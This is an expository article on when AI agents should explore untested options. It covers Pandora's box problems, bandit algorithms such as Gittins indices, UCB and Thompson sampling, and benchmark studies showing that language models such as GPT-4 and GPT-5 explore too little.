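Under Weitzman's rule, the agent can apply this threshold to each path without considering the other untested paths. If any path is above its threshold, the agent should keep exploring. Otherwise, it should commit to the best option it has. The time it has already spent on failed tests doesn't matter. After five failures, a sixth path is as worth testing as it was at the start, as long as the agent learned nothing about it from those failures.

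That last condition often fails in software. Two libraries may depend on the same driver, so when one fails, the other becomes less likely to work. Weitzman thought it plausible that an agent should favour boxes whose contents reveal a lot about other boxes, but he saw no simple rule for doing so. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) notes that little is known about the general problem with correlated rewards. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (2025) gives a method for a version in which the searcher minimises the cost of opening boxes plus the price of the one it takes. For the version that maximises rewards, it cites a 2020 result that rules out any guaranteed fraction of the best possible payoff.

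The rule can also fail when the agent is short of time. If the coding agent has time for only one test, it should choose the modest method, which saves an average of 45 minutes after subtracting the time spent testing, compared with 25 for the long shot. Weitzman notes that when a searcher can open only some of the boxes, choosing which ones to consider is hard, although his rule still gives the right order once those are chosen. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) presents an algorithm that guarantees half of the best expected payoff when boxes have deadlines.

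The rule extends to paths that an agent examines in stages, for example by reading the documentation, then running a small sample, then trying the whole job. Beyhaghi and Cai report that Kleinberg and colleagues found a reservation value for each stage. The agent always works on the path with the highest current value, and may drop a path partway through and return to it later. This version assumes that the agent must finish every stage of a path before adopting it.

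### Adopting a path without testing it

In the Pandora's box problem, the searcher must open a box before taking what is inside. An AI agent can usually choose a path without checking it first, for example by installing a library and building on it without a trial. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied the version in which the searcher may take a box unopened, which researchers call nonobligatory inspection.

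In the coding example, an agent that has tested the long shot and seen it fail could adopt the modest method without testing it. If a failed method wastes no time, this saves 50 minutes on average, compared with 45 if the agent tests it first, and raises the whole plan's average saving from 65.5 minutes to 70. But if adopting a bad method would waste more than 10 minutes, the agent should test the modest method first.

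Doval captures this choice with a second number for each box, the backup value b, which satisfies

c = E[max(b − X, 0)]

The value b is the fallback payoff at which opening the box and taking it unopened are equally good. With one box left, the agent should take it unopened if its fallback is below b, open it if the fallback is between b and z, and keep the fallback if it is above z. For the archive method with a perfect test, b = c/(1 − p) − L, where L is the 200 minutes the agent loses if it adopts a bad method. The fallback here is the default path, which counts as zero, so the agent should adopt the method untested only if b is above zero. That happens when p is above 95%, the same upper limit as before.

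When there are several boxes, being able to take one unopened can change which to open first. In Doval's example, a student is choosing between two schools, and visiting either costs 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. The reservation values are 4 for A and 2.5 for B, so under Weitzman's rule the student visits A first. But if the student can accept a place without a visit, the best plan is to visit B first. If B is worth 0, the student accepts A without visiting it. If B is worth 3, the student visits A to see whether it is worth 5. This plan is worth about 2.63 on average, compared with 2.56 for visiting A first.

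Doval then adds school C, which is probably worthless but has a 5% chance of being worth 10. The student should visit C first and stop if it is worth 10. If it is worth 1.5, the student should visit A next, and if it is worth 0, B next. The choice between A and B depends on C's value, so no fixed ranking of the schools can describe this plan.

Fu, Li and Liu (2022) proved in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can find it in every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of boxes. Their proof turns a known hard problem, splitting a set of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, into a question about the order in which to open boxes. They also gave an algorithm that gets as close to the best payoff as the user wants, but it takes longer when the user wants more precision.

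Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, independently found such an algorithm and showed that the best plan has a fairly simple form. The searcher starts by opening boxes in a fixed order. If it finds a good enough reward, it switches to Weitzman's rule for the remaining boxes and never takes an unopened box. Otherwise, it eventually takes one particular box without opening it. The hard part is choosing the initial order and that box.

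Simpler plans do reasonably well. Fu and colleagues point out that a searcher can guarantee half of the best payoff by either following Weitzman's rule or taking the box with the highest average value unopened, whichever plan is better. The guarantee rises to 80% if the searcher also considers plans that choose one box in advance that may be taken but never opened. *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (2024) uses randomisation to turn these problems into ones where a box must be opened before it can be taken. This gave the first approximation algorithms for harder versions in which the searcher picks a combination of boxes.

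An agent can avoid these complications for most unlikely paths. Doval proved that once the searcher's fallback is at least as good as every remaining backup value, the option to take a box unopened is worthless and Weitzman's rule is optimal again. An agent with a working default path usually has such a fallback, because adopting a bad method would waste far more time than testing it.

### When one probe is too weak

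So far, we have assumed that one test shows whether a path is good. When tests are noisy, an agent that judges each test on its own can reject them all as useless, even though a series of them would be worthwhile.

Suppose the archive method has a 10% chance of working, and a 4-minute test passes 80% of good methods and 20% of bad ones. Passing the test raises the probability that the method works to 0.08/0.26, or 31%. The agent would adopt the method only at 40% or higher, so the test can't change its decision and running it would waste 4 minutes.

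Suppose the agent plans to run a second test if the first one passes, and to adopt the method only if both do. Two passes raise the probability that the method works to 64%. There is a 6.4% chance that the method works and passes both tests, which saves 300 minutes, and a 3.6% chance that it passes both but doesn't work, which wastes 200. Before counting the time spent testing, the average gain is 0.064 × 300 − 0.036 × 200 = 12 minutes. The agent always runs the first test and runs the second 26% of the time, so testing takes about 5 minutes on average, which leaves an average gain of about 7 minutes.

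The exploration threshold depends on how many tests the agent considers. It is 15.7% with a single test, but falls to 6.5% if the agent has the option of a second test after a pass. If the agent can test without limit, the best plan is to adopt the method when passes outnumber failures by four and give up as soon as failures outnumber passes by one. Starting from 10%, that plan gains about 14 minutes on average.

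These figures hold only if the tests make independent errors. Running the same sample again would probably repeat any mistake, so it would add almost no information. The agent needs a test that could fail for a different reason, such as one on a sample from another part of the archive.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave a general version of this problem in 1984. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates their theorem. Let θ measure how informative a signal is, with θ = 0 for pure noise, and let V(θ) be the best expected payoff of an agent that sees it. Under certain conditions, V has a slope of zero or less at θ = 0. If each unit of information has a positive price, a small enough amount costs more than it is worth, even if a larger amount would be worth its price. Information can therefore have increasing returns at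 first, whereas economists usually expect the first unit of a good to be the most valuable.

The theorem requires the probabilities of the signals to change smoothly as θ rises from zero. It also requires the agent's best choice to change continuously, starting from a single action that it would take whatever the signal. The archive agent meets the second condition because a weak signal doesn't change its choice. At a 10% prior, a pass must be at least six times as likely for a good method as for a bad one to raise the probability that the method is good to 40%. With pass rates of 80% and 20%, it is only four times as likely.

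Whether the theorem applies depends on how information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the agent's probabilities move on average, and lets the agent choose the most useful signal of a given size. The first small amount then always has a positive value per unit, because the agent can choose a signal that usually reveals nothing but occasionally settles the question. At a 10% prior, a check with a one-in-ten chance of revealing for certain whether the archive method works is worth 3 minutes, while one that always gives a faint hint is worth nothing. If the signal is instead the least useful one of its size, Whitmeyer finds that small amounts are almost always worthless. An agent with little time should therefore look for a quick check that might settle the question, such as searching the documentation for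 a statement that the method can't handle its files.

The same difficulty arises when an agent compares many options using noisy measurements. In *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, Frazier and Powell (2010) studied how to divide a fixed budget of measurements when the goal is to pick the best option at the end. If there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some than to measure all of them equally, since spreading the measurements thinly may leave too little evidence to tell any of them apart. An agent with twenty possible fixes and time for twenty noisy trials may do better to test five of them four times each. Returns eventually diminish once each alternative has had enough measurements.

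### The cost of deciding whether to probe

These calculations also use time and computing power. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory that treats a computation as an action, whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the loss from the delay. Calculating that value exactly could take longer than the computation itself, so they approximated it by estimating how much one more step of thought would help if the agent acted immediately afterwards. This has the same weakness as judging the archive tests one at a time, because an agent may stop thinking when no single step can change its choice, even though several steps together could. In 2012, Nicholas Hay, Russell and colleagues treated choosing computations as a problem of spending resources on evidence before picking an option, and they also needed approximations.

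For a path that the agent can test once, it can calculate the reservation value with a line of arithmetic. The calculation is harder for investigations with many stages. Scully and Terenin describe efficient methods for paths with a finite number of possible states, but computing the values is still difficult when the number of states is infinite. The agent also has to estimate the inputs to the formula. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third as much on predicting a task's cost as on doing the task, which suggests that estimating the inputs can cost more than calculating the value.

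The agent can limit how long it deliberates by considering what it would do without deliberating. If it would run the probe anyway, deliberating can save at most the time the probe takes, so the agent should not spend twenty seconds deciding whether to run a five-second file search. If it would skip the probe, deliberating can gain at most what the probe would have gained, which is 20 minutes for a perfect ten-minute test of the archive method at a 10% chance.

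## How does a long horizon change the threshold?

If an agent can use a finding only once, the expected benefit to that one decision has to justify the effort of exploring. Each further use adds to the benefit without requiring more exploration. An agent that will face the same choice many times should therefore check paths that would be too unlikely to check in a one-off job.

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each of T rounds. The known option pays 0.5 every time. The unknown option always pays 1 with probability p and otherwise always pays 0, so one trial reveals which kind it is. An agent that never tries it earns 0.5T. An agent that tries it in the first round earns T if it is good. If it is bad, the agent earns nothing in that round and 0.5 in each of the other T − 1. Trying it is better on average when

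pT + (1 − p) × 0.5(T − 1) > 0.5T

which simplifies to

p > 1/(T + 1)

The exploration threshold falls from 50% for one round to 10% for nine and 1% for ninety-nine. This is because the agent loses 0.5 only once if the option is bad, but gains 0.5 in every round if it is good.

The agent doesn't need to know exactly how many rounds it has, because the formula also works with the expected number. If the work has a 10% chance of ending after each round, it lasts ten rounds on average and the threshold is 1 in 11. The threshold is higher when the known option is better. If that option yields 0.9 a round instead of 0.5, a good discovery adds only 0.1 a round, and the threshold over ninety-nine rounds rises from 1% to 8.3%.

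A long horizon can also justify continuing to explore after many failures. Suppose the agent has an unlimited supply of unknown options, each with an independent 5% chance of being good. With R rounds left, another trial is worthwhile if 5% is more than 1/(R + 1), so the agent should keep trying new options until it finds a good one or only 19 rounds remain. Over 99 rounds, this plan earns about 80 on average, while staying with the known option earns 49.5. Giving up after five failures earns about 58 on average.

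The archive example changes in a similar way when the agent has more archives to process. The new method saves 300 minutes on each archive if it works. If it doesn't, we assume the agent finds out on the first archive, wastes 200 minutes once and returns to its default path. The table uses the imperfect ten-minute sample, which passes 80% of good methods and 10% of bad ones.

| Archives to process | Lowest chance that justifies the sample | Chance above which to adopt the method untested |
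|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 56.7% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 21.8% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.8% |

Both limits fall as the number of archives grows. With ten archives and a 30% chance of success, the agent should skip the sample and use the method on the first archive, because that use also tests the method. The sample would wrongly reject a good method one time in five, and with ten archives that mistake would give up 3,000 minutes of saved time.

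### The bandit problem and regret

An agent often can't tell how good an option is from one trial. A search tool might return a useful page six times out of ten, and an agent can learn that rate only by using the tool repeatedly. In the standard bandit problem, an agent chooses one of K options, called arms, in each of T rounds. Each arm gives a random reward from a fixed distribution that the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose.

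Researchers judge a strategy by its regret, which is the reward lost compared with having taken the best option throughout. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and y(t) is the agent's reward in round t, then

R(T) = Tμ* − E[Σ y(t)]

If the best arm succeeds 60% of the time and the agent averages 540 successes in 1,000 rounds, its regret is 60. The agent can't calculate its regret, because it would need to know the best arm already.

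An agent that always picks the arm with the highest estimate can lose reward indefinitely. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated such an agent in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, using three arms that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the worst arm succeeds on its first two tries, the agent rates it above the 50% it assumes for the others and may never try them. Its regret then grows by 0.2 every round. Herbert Robbins's 1952 strategy for two arms avoids this. Its average regret per round falls to zero as the horizon grows, according to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024), but nobody knew the smallest achievable regret until 1985.

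### The Gittins index

The best strategy seems hard to find because the value of trying one arm depends on what the agent might later learn about all the others. Scully and Terenin repeat a story in which a well-known researcher, told that somebody had solved the bandit problem, replied that it was not the kind of problem that could be solved. But John Gittins had found a case in which the agent can evaluate each arm separately.

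His solution applies when the work has no fixed end and the agent discounts future rewards geometrically, multiplying a reward t rounds away by γ^t for some γ below 1. This is equivalent to a constant chance of 1 − γ that the work ends after each round. An arm's Gittins index is based on a hypothetical choice between that arm and a guaranteed reward of λ per round, which the agent can switch to permanently at any time. The index is the λ at which the agent is indifferent between starting with the arm and taking the guaranteed reward from the beginning. The best strategy is to play the arm with the highest index, update that arm's index after seeing the reward, and repeat. Weitzman's reservation value is the same quantity for a box that the agent opens once.

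In the opening example, the unknown option's index is pT/(pT + 1 − p), where T is the expected number of rounds. An option with a 10% chance of being good has an index of 0.1 if the agent expects one round, 0.53 if it expects ten and 0.92 if it expects a hundred. An agent that expects a hundred rounds should therefore try the unknown option even if it already has one that yields 0.9.

The same reasoning works for a noisy arm with a fixed number of rounds. Suppose an arm's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With one round left, its index is 0.5, its average success rate. With two rounds left, the agent can play once and continue only if it succeeds, in which case the chance of another success is two-thirds. On average, this gives 5/6 of a success (1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3) from 1.5 plays, so the index is 0.556 per play. With three rounds left, the index is 0.591. The amount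 above 0.5 is the value of being able to act on what the agent learns.

*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) explains that choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal in general only under geometric discounting. With a fixed number of rounds, this strategy is optimal for choosing between one uncertain arm and one known arm, but it may not be when several are uncertain. The shortfall seems mild, since Lattimore proved that its regret still grows only logarithmically with the horizon, and the strategy performed well in simulations. Researchers usually approximate the index for noisy arms, whose records of successes and failures can take infinitely many forms.

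### Exploring first and committing later

A simpler strategy is explore-then-commit. In its basic form, the agent tries each arm N times, then uses the arm with the best average for the rest of the task. If N is too small, the agent may pick the wrong arm, and if N is too large, it wastes rounds on bad arms. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that if the agent knows nothing about the arms, N should grow roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the total number of rounds. With a horizon 1,000 times longer, the agent explores about 100 times as much, but the share of rounds it uses for exploring falls to about a tenth of what it was.

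An agent can do better by letting the results determine when to stop exploring. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) considers a company that alternates between two website layouts until it is confident which is better, then keeps that one. If rewards are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and Δ is the unknown gap between the two averages, the regret of the best such strategy approaches 4 ln(T)/Δ as the number of rounds, T, grows. A strategy that can switch at any time achieves 2 ln(T)/Δ. For a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, these formulas give about 74 and 37. The difference arises because an agent that has committed can't switch if its choice starts to perform poorly.

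*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) points out that this penalty depends on how the agent explores before it commits. If the agent could divide its trials unevenly, a strategy that kept exploring until the last round would also count as explore-then-commit, and the penalty would disappear.

In bandit theory, switching between options usually takes no extra time or effort. A website can show a different layout to the next visitor, but a coding agent that builds on a library may need hours to replace it. Committing early then makes more sense, and accepting twice the minimum regret may be much better than rewriting the code repeatedly.

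### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

Lai and Robbins introduced another approach in 1985. For each arm, the agent calculates an upper confidence bound, which is roughly the highest average reward that would be plausible given the results so far. It then plays the arm with the highest bound. In a common version called UCB1, the bound for an arm that the agent has played n times by round t is

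average reward so far + √(2 ln(t)/n)

An arm can have a high bound because it has performed well or because the agent has rarely tried it. Playing an arm repeatedly shrinks the second term, so if the arm is bad, its bound eventually falls below another arm's.

Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms. The agent has tried the first arm 1,000 times with 600 successes, the second 1,000 times with 400, and the third five times with two. The UCB1 bounds are about 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so the agent plays the third arm next. No success rate can exceed 1, so a bound of 2.14 just means that five trials rule out very little. If the third arm keeps succeeding 40% of the time, the agent will play it about 140 more times before returning to the first.

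Thompson sampling, William Thompson's answer to the problem of the two treatments, chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the agent's current beliefs. The agent starts with a prior over each arm's success rate and updates it after every result. In each round, it draws one plausible success rate for each arm from those beliefs and plays the arm with the highest draw. In the same example, Russo and colleagues calculate that the agent picks the first arm 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time and the second almost never. An agent that explores by choosing arms uniformly at random would explore the second arm as often as the third, even though the second is very unlikely to be the best.

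Thompson sampling works less well when time is short. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who plays a machine with many arms while waiting for friends. If the gambler expects fewer plays than there are arms, looking for the best arm makes little sense, and the gambler should settle for the best of the first few. A variant called satisficing Thompson sampling looks for an arm that is good enough.

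Another weakness, which matters more for AI agents, is that Thompson sampling never chooses an action that can't be the best, even if it would reveal which action is. Suppose exactly one of 20 actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. A 21st action gives a reward of at most 0.5, but that reward reveals which of the 20 is good. Thompson sampling tries the 20 one at a time and needs 10.5 tries on average to find the good one, while an agent that started with the 21st action would find it on its second move. Reading documentation is often a revealing action, because it doesn't complete any of the work but can show which of many methods will. An agent should therefore value a probe by what it reveals about every path, which the bandit strategies above don't do.

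### How often to try an inferior option

Lai and Robbins also proved that an agent has to keep trying arms that look inferior. As Ren and Zhang restate the result, a good strategy must play each inferior arm at least about

ln(T)/KL

times when the horizon T is long. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results from the inferior arm would distinguish it from the best one. For arms that either succeed or fail, with success rates q for the inferior arm and q* for the best, it equals

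KL = q ln(q/q*) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q*))

A rough argument shows where the logarithm comes from. The best arm can look inferior after a run of bad luck. The chance that it still looks inferior after n trials shrinks roughly as e^(−n × KL). If the agent abandons this arm, it loses some reward in every remaining round, so the total loss is proportional to T. To stop the expected loss from growing with T, the chance of this mistake must fall to about 1/T, which requires about ln(T)/KL trials.

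The table applies the formula to an agent whose best arm succeeds 60% of the time.

| Success rate of the inferior arm | Trials over 1,000 rounds | Trials over 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 25 |
| 40% | 85 | 170 |
| 50% | 338 | 677 |

When the horizon grows from a thousand rounds to a million, the number of exploratory trials only doubles. The share of rounds spent on the arm with a 40% success rate falls from 8.5% to less than 0.02%. An agent with a longer horizon should therefore explore more in total but much less per round.

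The bound applies only to strategies whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the arms' success rates. Otherwise, a strategy that always played the first arm would be a counterexample, since it has no regret when the first arm is best. The bound also describes the long run, and Garivier and colleagues note that regret can be lower over a limited number of rounds.

An agent with a short horizon can often ignore small differences between options. If one tool works 60% of the time and another 55%, using the worse one for all 40 jobs produces two fewer successes on average. Telling the two apart reliably would take hundreds of trials.

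### Why most bandit strategies set no probability threshold

The opening example shows how these strategies differ from a rule based on p. With nine rounds, an unknown option is worth trying if it has at least a 10% chance of being good. An agent using UCB1 tries every arm once at the start, so it would try the option even at 1%, losing 0.45 on average. Thompson sampling uses p but not the number of rounds. With ninety-nine rounds and a 10% chance, the agent should try the option immediately, but Thompson sampling would wait nine rounds on average before trying it.

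UCB1 and basic explore-then-commit have no threshold because they don't use a prior. They were designed for guarantees that hold for every possible set of arms, even those where the least promising arm is the best. Thompson sampling's guarantees also concern regret over many rounds, so the exact timing of one trial matters little. The Gittins index does imply a threshold, because the agent tries an arm only when that arm has the highest index. But the threshold depends on the size and noise of the rewards, the best option so far and the time left, so no single probability works for all tasks.

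An AI agent is usually closer to the situation Gittins studied than to the one UCB1 was designed for. A coding agent can't try every library once, but it often knows something about a library before using it. If its estimates are reasonably well calibrated, it should use them to skip most options.

### Rewards at the end of a long chain

In a bandit problem, the agent faces the same arms whatever it did in the previous round, but in most agent tasks, earlier actions affect what the agent can do next. For example, to find out whether a new database would speed up a program, an agent may have to install it, convert the data and rewrite several functions before it can run the first useful test.

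Bayes-adaptive planning extends the earlier calculations to such tasks by treating the agent's beliefs as part of its state. The planner computes the possible results of each action and how each result would change those beliefs. It then works backwards from the last step to find the action with the highest expected total reward. This total already includes the value of what the agent would learn, so exploration doesn't need a separate bonus.

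In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), Osband, Van Roy and colleagues call the resulting policy the gold standard for efficient exploration but say it is intractable for problems of practical interest. With two actions and two possible results at each step, a planner looking 20 steps ahead would have to consider more than a trillion histories.

An example called deep-sea exploration shows what goes wrong with simpler methods. A diver starts at the top left of a grid with N rows and N columns. At each step, the diver moves down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to contain treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of -1. The diver can reach it only by moving right every time, which carries a total penalty of 0.01. At each new position, the diver has to learn which of two controls moves it right.

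A diver who chooses controls at random reaches the chest with probability 1/2^N, so finding out what is inside takes 2^N attempts on average. That is 1,024 attempts for a grid with 10 rows and about a quadrillion for one with 50. A diver who usually acts on the best current estimate and occasionally deviates at random doesn't solve the problem either, because one wrong move ruins the attempt.

A diver who values only the information from the next move does even worse. Once the diver knows which control means "right" in the first position, moving right there brings a small penalty and no immediate new information, so the diver stops moving right and never reaches the chest.

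Osband and colleagues call the solution deep exploration, in which the agent considers what an action will allow it to learn later. A diver who assumes the chest contains treasure until proven wrong will move right whenever possible. Each attempt reveals the correct control in at least one new position, so the diver reaches the chest within N attempts. The best strategy takes (N + 1)/2 attempts on average, or 25.5 for the 50-row grid.

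The threshold from the opening example still works if the agent evaluates the whole route as one probe. Suppose the diver knows the way and has 100 attempts left. Treasure would be worth 0.99 on every attempt, while a bomb would lose the diver 1.01 once. Opening the chest is worthwhile if the chance of treasure is above about 1%. If the agent evaluated each step separately, the same route would look worthless until the last move.

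The agent also has to follow a plan for long enough to learn from it. Russo and colleagues tested Thompson sampling on a chain with a possible reward at either end. An agent that drew a new set of beliefs at every step kept changing direction and needed exponentially more attempts as the chain got longer, while one that kept a single set for the whole attempt found where the reward was in one attempt.

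A language-model agent rarely faces a chain as difficult as this, because it doesn't choose its actions at random. If it has a 95% chance of choosing correctly at each of 50 steps, it completes the chain 7.7% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 61% of the time. Real tasks also provide intermediate evidence, such as a program that compiles or an error message that changes. Paths that look unpromising until the end are still difficult, because an agent that reconsiders after every disappointing step will rarely finish one.

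### Findings that an agent forgets

A language model's weights usually don't change during a task, so an agent's findings last only as long as they remain in its context or in a file it will read again. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes agents that gather information in one attempt at a task and keep it in context for the next. If the harness clears the context between attempts, the exploration is wasted unless the agent saved its findings to a file.

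Suppose an agent has ninety-nine rounds, but its harness clears the context after every nine. This raises the threshold from 1% to 10%. If the unknown option has a 5% chance of being good, an agent that remembers the result gains 2.0 on average by trying it once. An agent that forgets, and tries it again after every reset, loses 2.75 on average over the ninety-nine rounds. A one-line note would prevent this, so an agent should record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

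Remembering the results may not be enough if they are hard to use. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* that GPT-4 explored well only when the prompt contained a ready-made summary of past results, along with other aids. Good notes can also extend the horizon beyond the current task. If an agent records in a project's documentation that a library can't handle large files, later agents can use the finding, so a probe may be worthwhile for the project even if it isn't for the current task.

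### Deadlines and changing environments

With a fixed budget, exploration becomes less worthwhile as the work nears its end. In the opening example, a 1% chance is enough to justify trying an option in the first of ninety-nine rounds, but the last round requires a 50% chance. Lattimore notes that the Gittins index falls towards an arm's average reward near the end, while the upper confidence bound of an arm that the agent isn't playing keeps rising. An agent that followed the usual UCB rule would therefore keep returning to neglected options even when it had little time left to benefit from them.

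The risk of exploring can also rise suddenly. Suppose an agent has 100 minutes left and its default path takes 80. Two ten-minute probes use only spare time, but if the agent runs a third and finds nothing, it can no longer finish the task.

In a changing environment, what an agent learns can become outdated before the task ends. If a good option has a 10% chance of becoming useless after each round, the agent can use it for only ten rounds on average, so the threshold in the opening example stays at about 10% however long the task is. Russo and colleagues suggest exploring less aggressively when a system changes quickly, because the agent may never identify the best action before it changes. But bad options can also improve, so an agent that rejected a service because it was down should check again later if the service would be useful enough to justify the check.

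The agent has to estimate its horizon, and it can lose more by underestimating than by overestimating. Suppose the unknown option has a 5% chance of being good. If the agent expects ninety-nine rounds but gets only nine, trying the option loses 0.25 on average. If it skips the option because it expects only nine rounds, and then gets ninety-nine, it misses an average gain of 2.0. When unsure, it should therefore lean towards the longer estimate, provided that a failed trial uses up only one round and does no lasting damage.

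## Do language-model agents explore too little?

Researchers test whether language models explore too little by giving them tasks with hidden rewards and comparing their results with those of a simple benchmark policy. A model under-explores if it probes less than the benchmark would in the same task. Many models under-explore, including some released in 2026, but how badly depends on the task and on the tools and notes they have.

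### A bandit test for GPT-4

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 repeatedly choose among buttons that sometimes gave a reward. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. Before each choice, the model received a prompt with the rules, the number of rounds and the results so far.

The prompt's wording varied in five ways, with two options for each, which gave 32 designs. For example, the prompt could hint that the model should balance exploring with exploiting (using what it already knows), show an average for each button instead of the raw list of results, or let the model reason before answering.

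Most of these experiments had only 10 or 20 runs of 100 rounds, so luck hid the differences in total reward between good and bad strategies. The researchers therefore counted suffix failures, which are runs where the model never chooses the best button after a certain round, such as the halfway point.

In a longer experiment with 20 runs of 500 rounds, GPT-4 with the most basic prompt had suffix failures in more than 60% of runs. It behaved much like the greedy agent, which always picks the option with the best results so far and can get stuck on a bad one.

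Some models failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons about equally often without settling on one. Only GPT-4 did well, and only when it was given the averages and the hint and allowed to reason. In 40 runs of 200 rounds each, it then earned about as much as Thompson sampling. That it needed the averages suggests it had trouble keeping track of its results as well as deciding to explore.

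### Knowing what to do and doing it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the cause in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried four buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. They rarely tried a new button after the tenth round. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only nine.

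The smallest model mostly copied whichever choice appeared most often in its history, even if that choice had earned low rewards. The largest had mostly lost this habit but was still greedy, meaning it tended to choose the best of the buttons it had already tried. To test whether it lacked the knowledge to do better, Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm, calculate the bound for each button and act on the result. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet even when the reasoning was correct, the model made the greedy choice 58% of the time and chose the button its own calculation favoured only 21% of the time. Further training narrowed this gap, known as the knowing-doing gap.

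When the models had to try every button once before choosing freely, the largest one came close to UCB's results, so its main weakness in this task was gathering information rather than using it.

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. Their tasks included contextual bandits, where the best choice depends on circumstances that change from round to round. Every model they studied was worse at exploiting existing data than a simple linear regression. But the models helped explore large sets of options with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest sensible candidates. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separated the reward that models lost by failing to find good options from the reward they lost by misusing what they found. Models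 with stronger language and reasoning abilities tended to explore better.

### Easy traps and a fixed budget

JafariRaviz and colleagues designed three tasks in which mediocre solutions are easy to find and good ones are not. The model gets a fixed number of queries and is scored on the best value it finds, as a share of the highest possible value. A bad query therefore uses up one of the model's tries but doesn't lower its score. A model under-explores here when it makes too many queries close to points it has already examined.

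HillSearch is the hidden function described earlier. Its narrow peak has a height of 20, while the seven moderate peaks reach at most 5.

In TreeSearch, the model starts at the root of a tree and can query only points next to those it has already seen. The root leads to three good branches and three traps, each of which splits into five long chains. The first point in a trap is worth 2. The value rises by 1 at each of the next six steps, then by 1 every four steps. A good branch starts at 1 but rises by 4 at every step until it reaches 45. The trap looks better only at the first point, because the second is worth 3 in a trap and 5 in a good branch.

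In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 variables to true or false and is told how many of 120 hidden conditions it has satisfied. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which requires four variables to have the right values. Getting only three of the four right satisfies none of the 80 copies, and a random guess gets all four right one time in sixteen.

The benchmark for each task is an algorithm only a few lines long. For HillSearch, it spreads 80% of its queries across the range and makes the rest near the best point so far. For TreeSearch, it picks the next point at random but is more likely to pick one that follows a high value. For MaxSatSearch, it makes random guesses for half the budget, then takes the best guess and changes one variable at a time.

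On TreeSearch with 36 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.58 and the simple algorithm scored 0.94. An agent that picked a branch at random and followed it down would score 0.67 on average, reaching 45 half the time and about 15 otherwise. GPT-5 did worse, probably because the traps look better at first. With 60 queries, GPT-5 still scored only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the algorithm.

The researchers ran GPT-5, a 2025 model, with minimal reasoning. More reasoning might have helped, although the smaller GPT-5 mini's score on the same task fell from 0.67 to 0.53 when it reasoned more. Scores also varied between versions of a task. With 36 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.85 on one HillSearch function and 0.41 on another, while the algorithm scored 0.94 and 0.88.

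### Why splitting the budget helps

JafariRaviz and colleagues then divided the same number of queries among several independent runs and kept the best result. The table shows GPT-5's scores with a total of 48 queries.

| Task | One run of 48 | Two runs of 24 | Three runs of 16 | Four runs of 12 | Simple algorithm, one run of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
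| TreeSearch | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MaxSatSearch | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

A perfect searcher would gain nothing from splitting its query budget across separate runs. A single run could make all the same queries one after another and find the same best value. It could also use all the earlier results to choose better queries, whereas separate runs don't share results. If a model scores higher with a split budget, its single run must have used the queries badly.

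In TreeSearch, reaching the end of a good branch takes 12 queries, so 36 queries allow three full attempts. An agent that followed a random branch each time would find at least one good branch in seven cases out of eight and score about 0.90 on average. GPT-5 scored 0.93 when the 36 queries were split into three runs of 12. With four runs of nine, no run could reach the end of a branch, and its score dropped to 0.65. The three-way split helped because it forced GPT-5 to leave a bad branch, which it could have done at any time in a single run.

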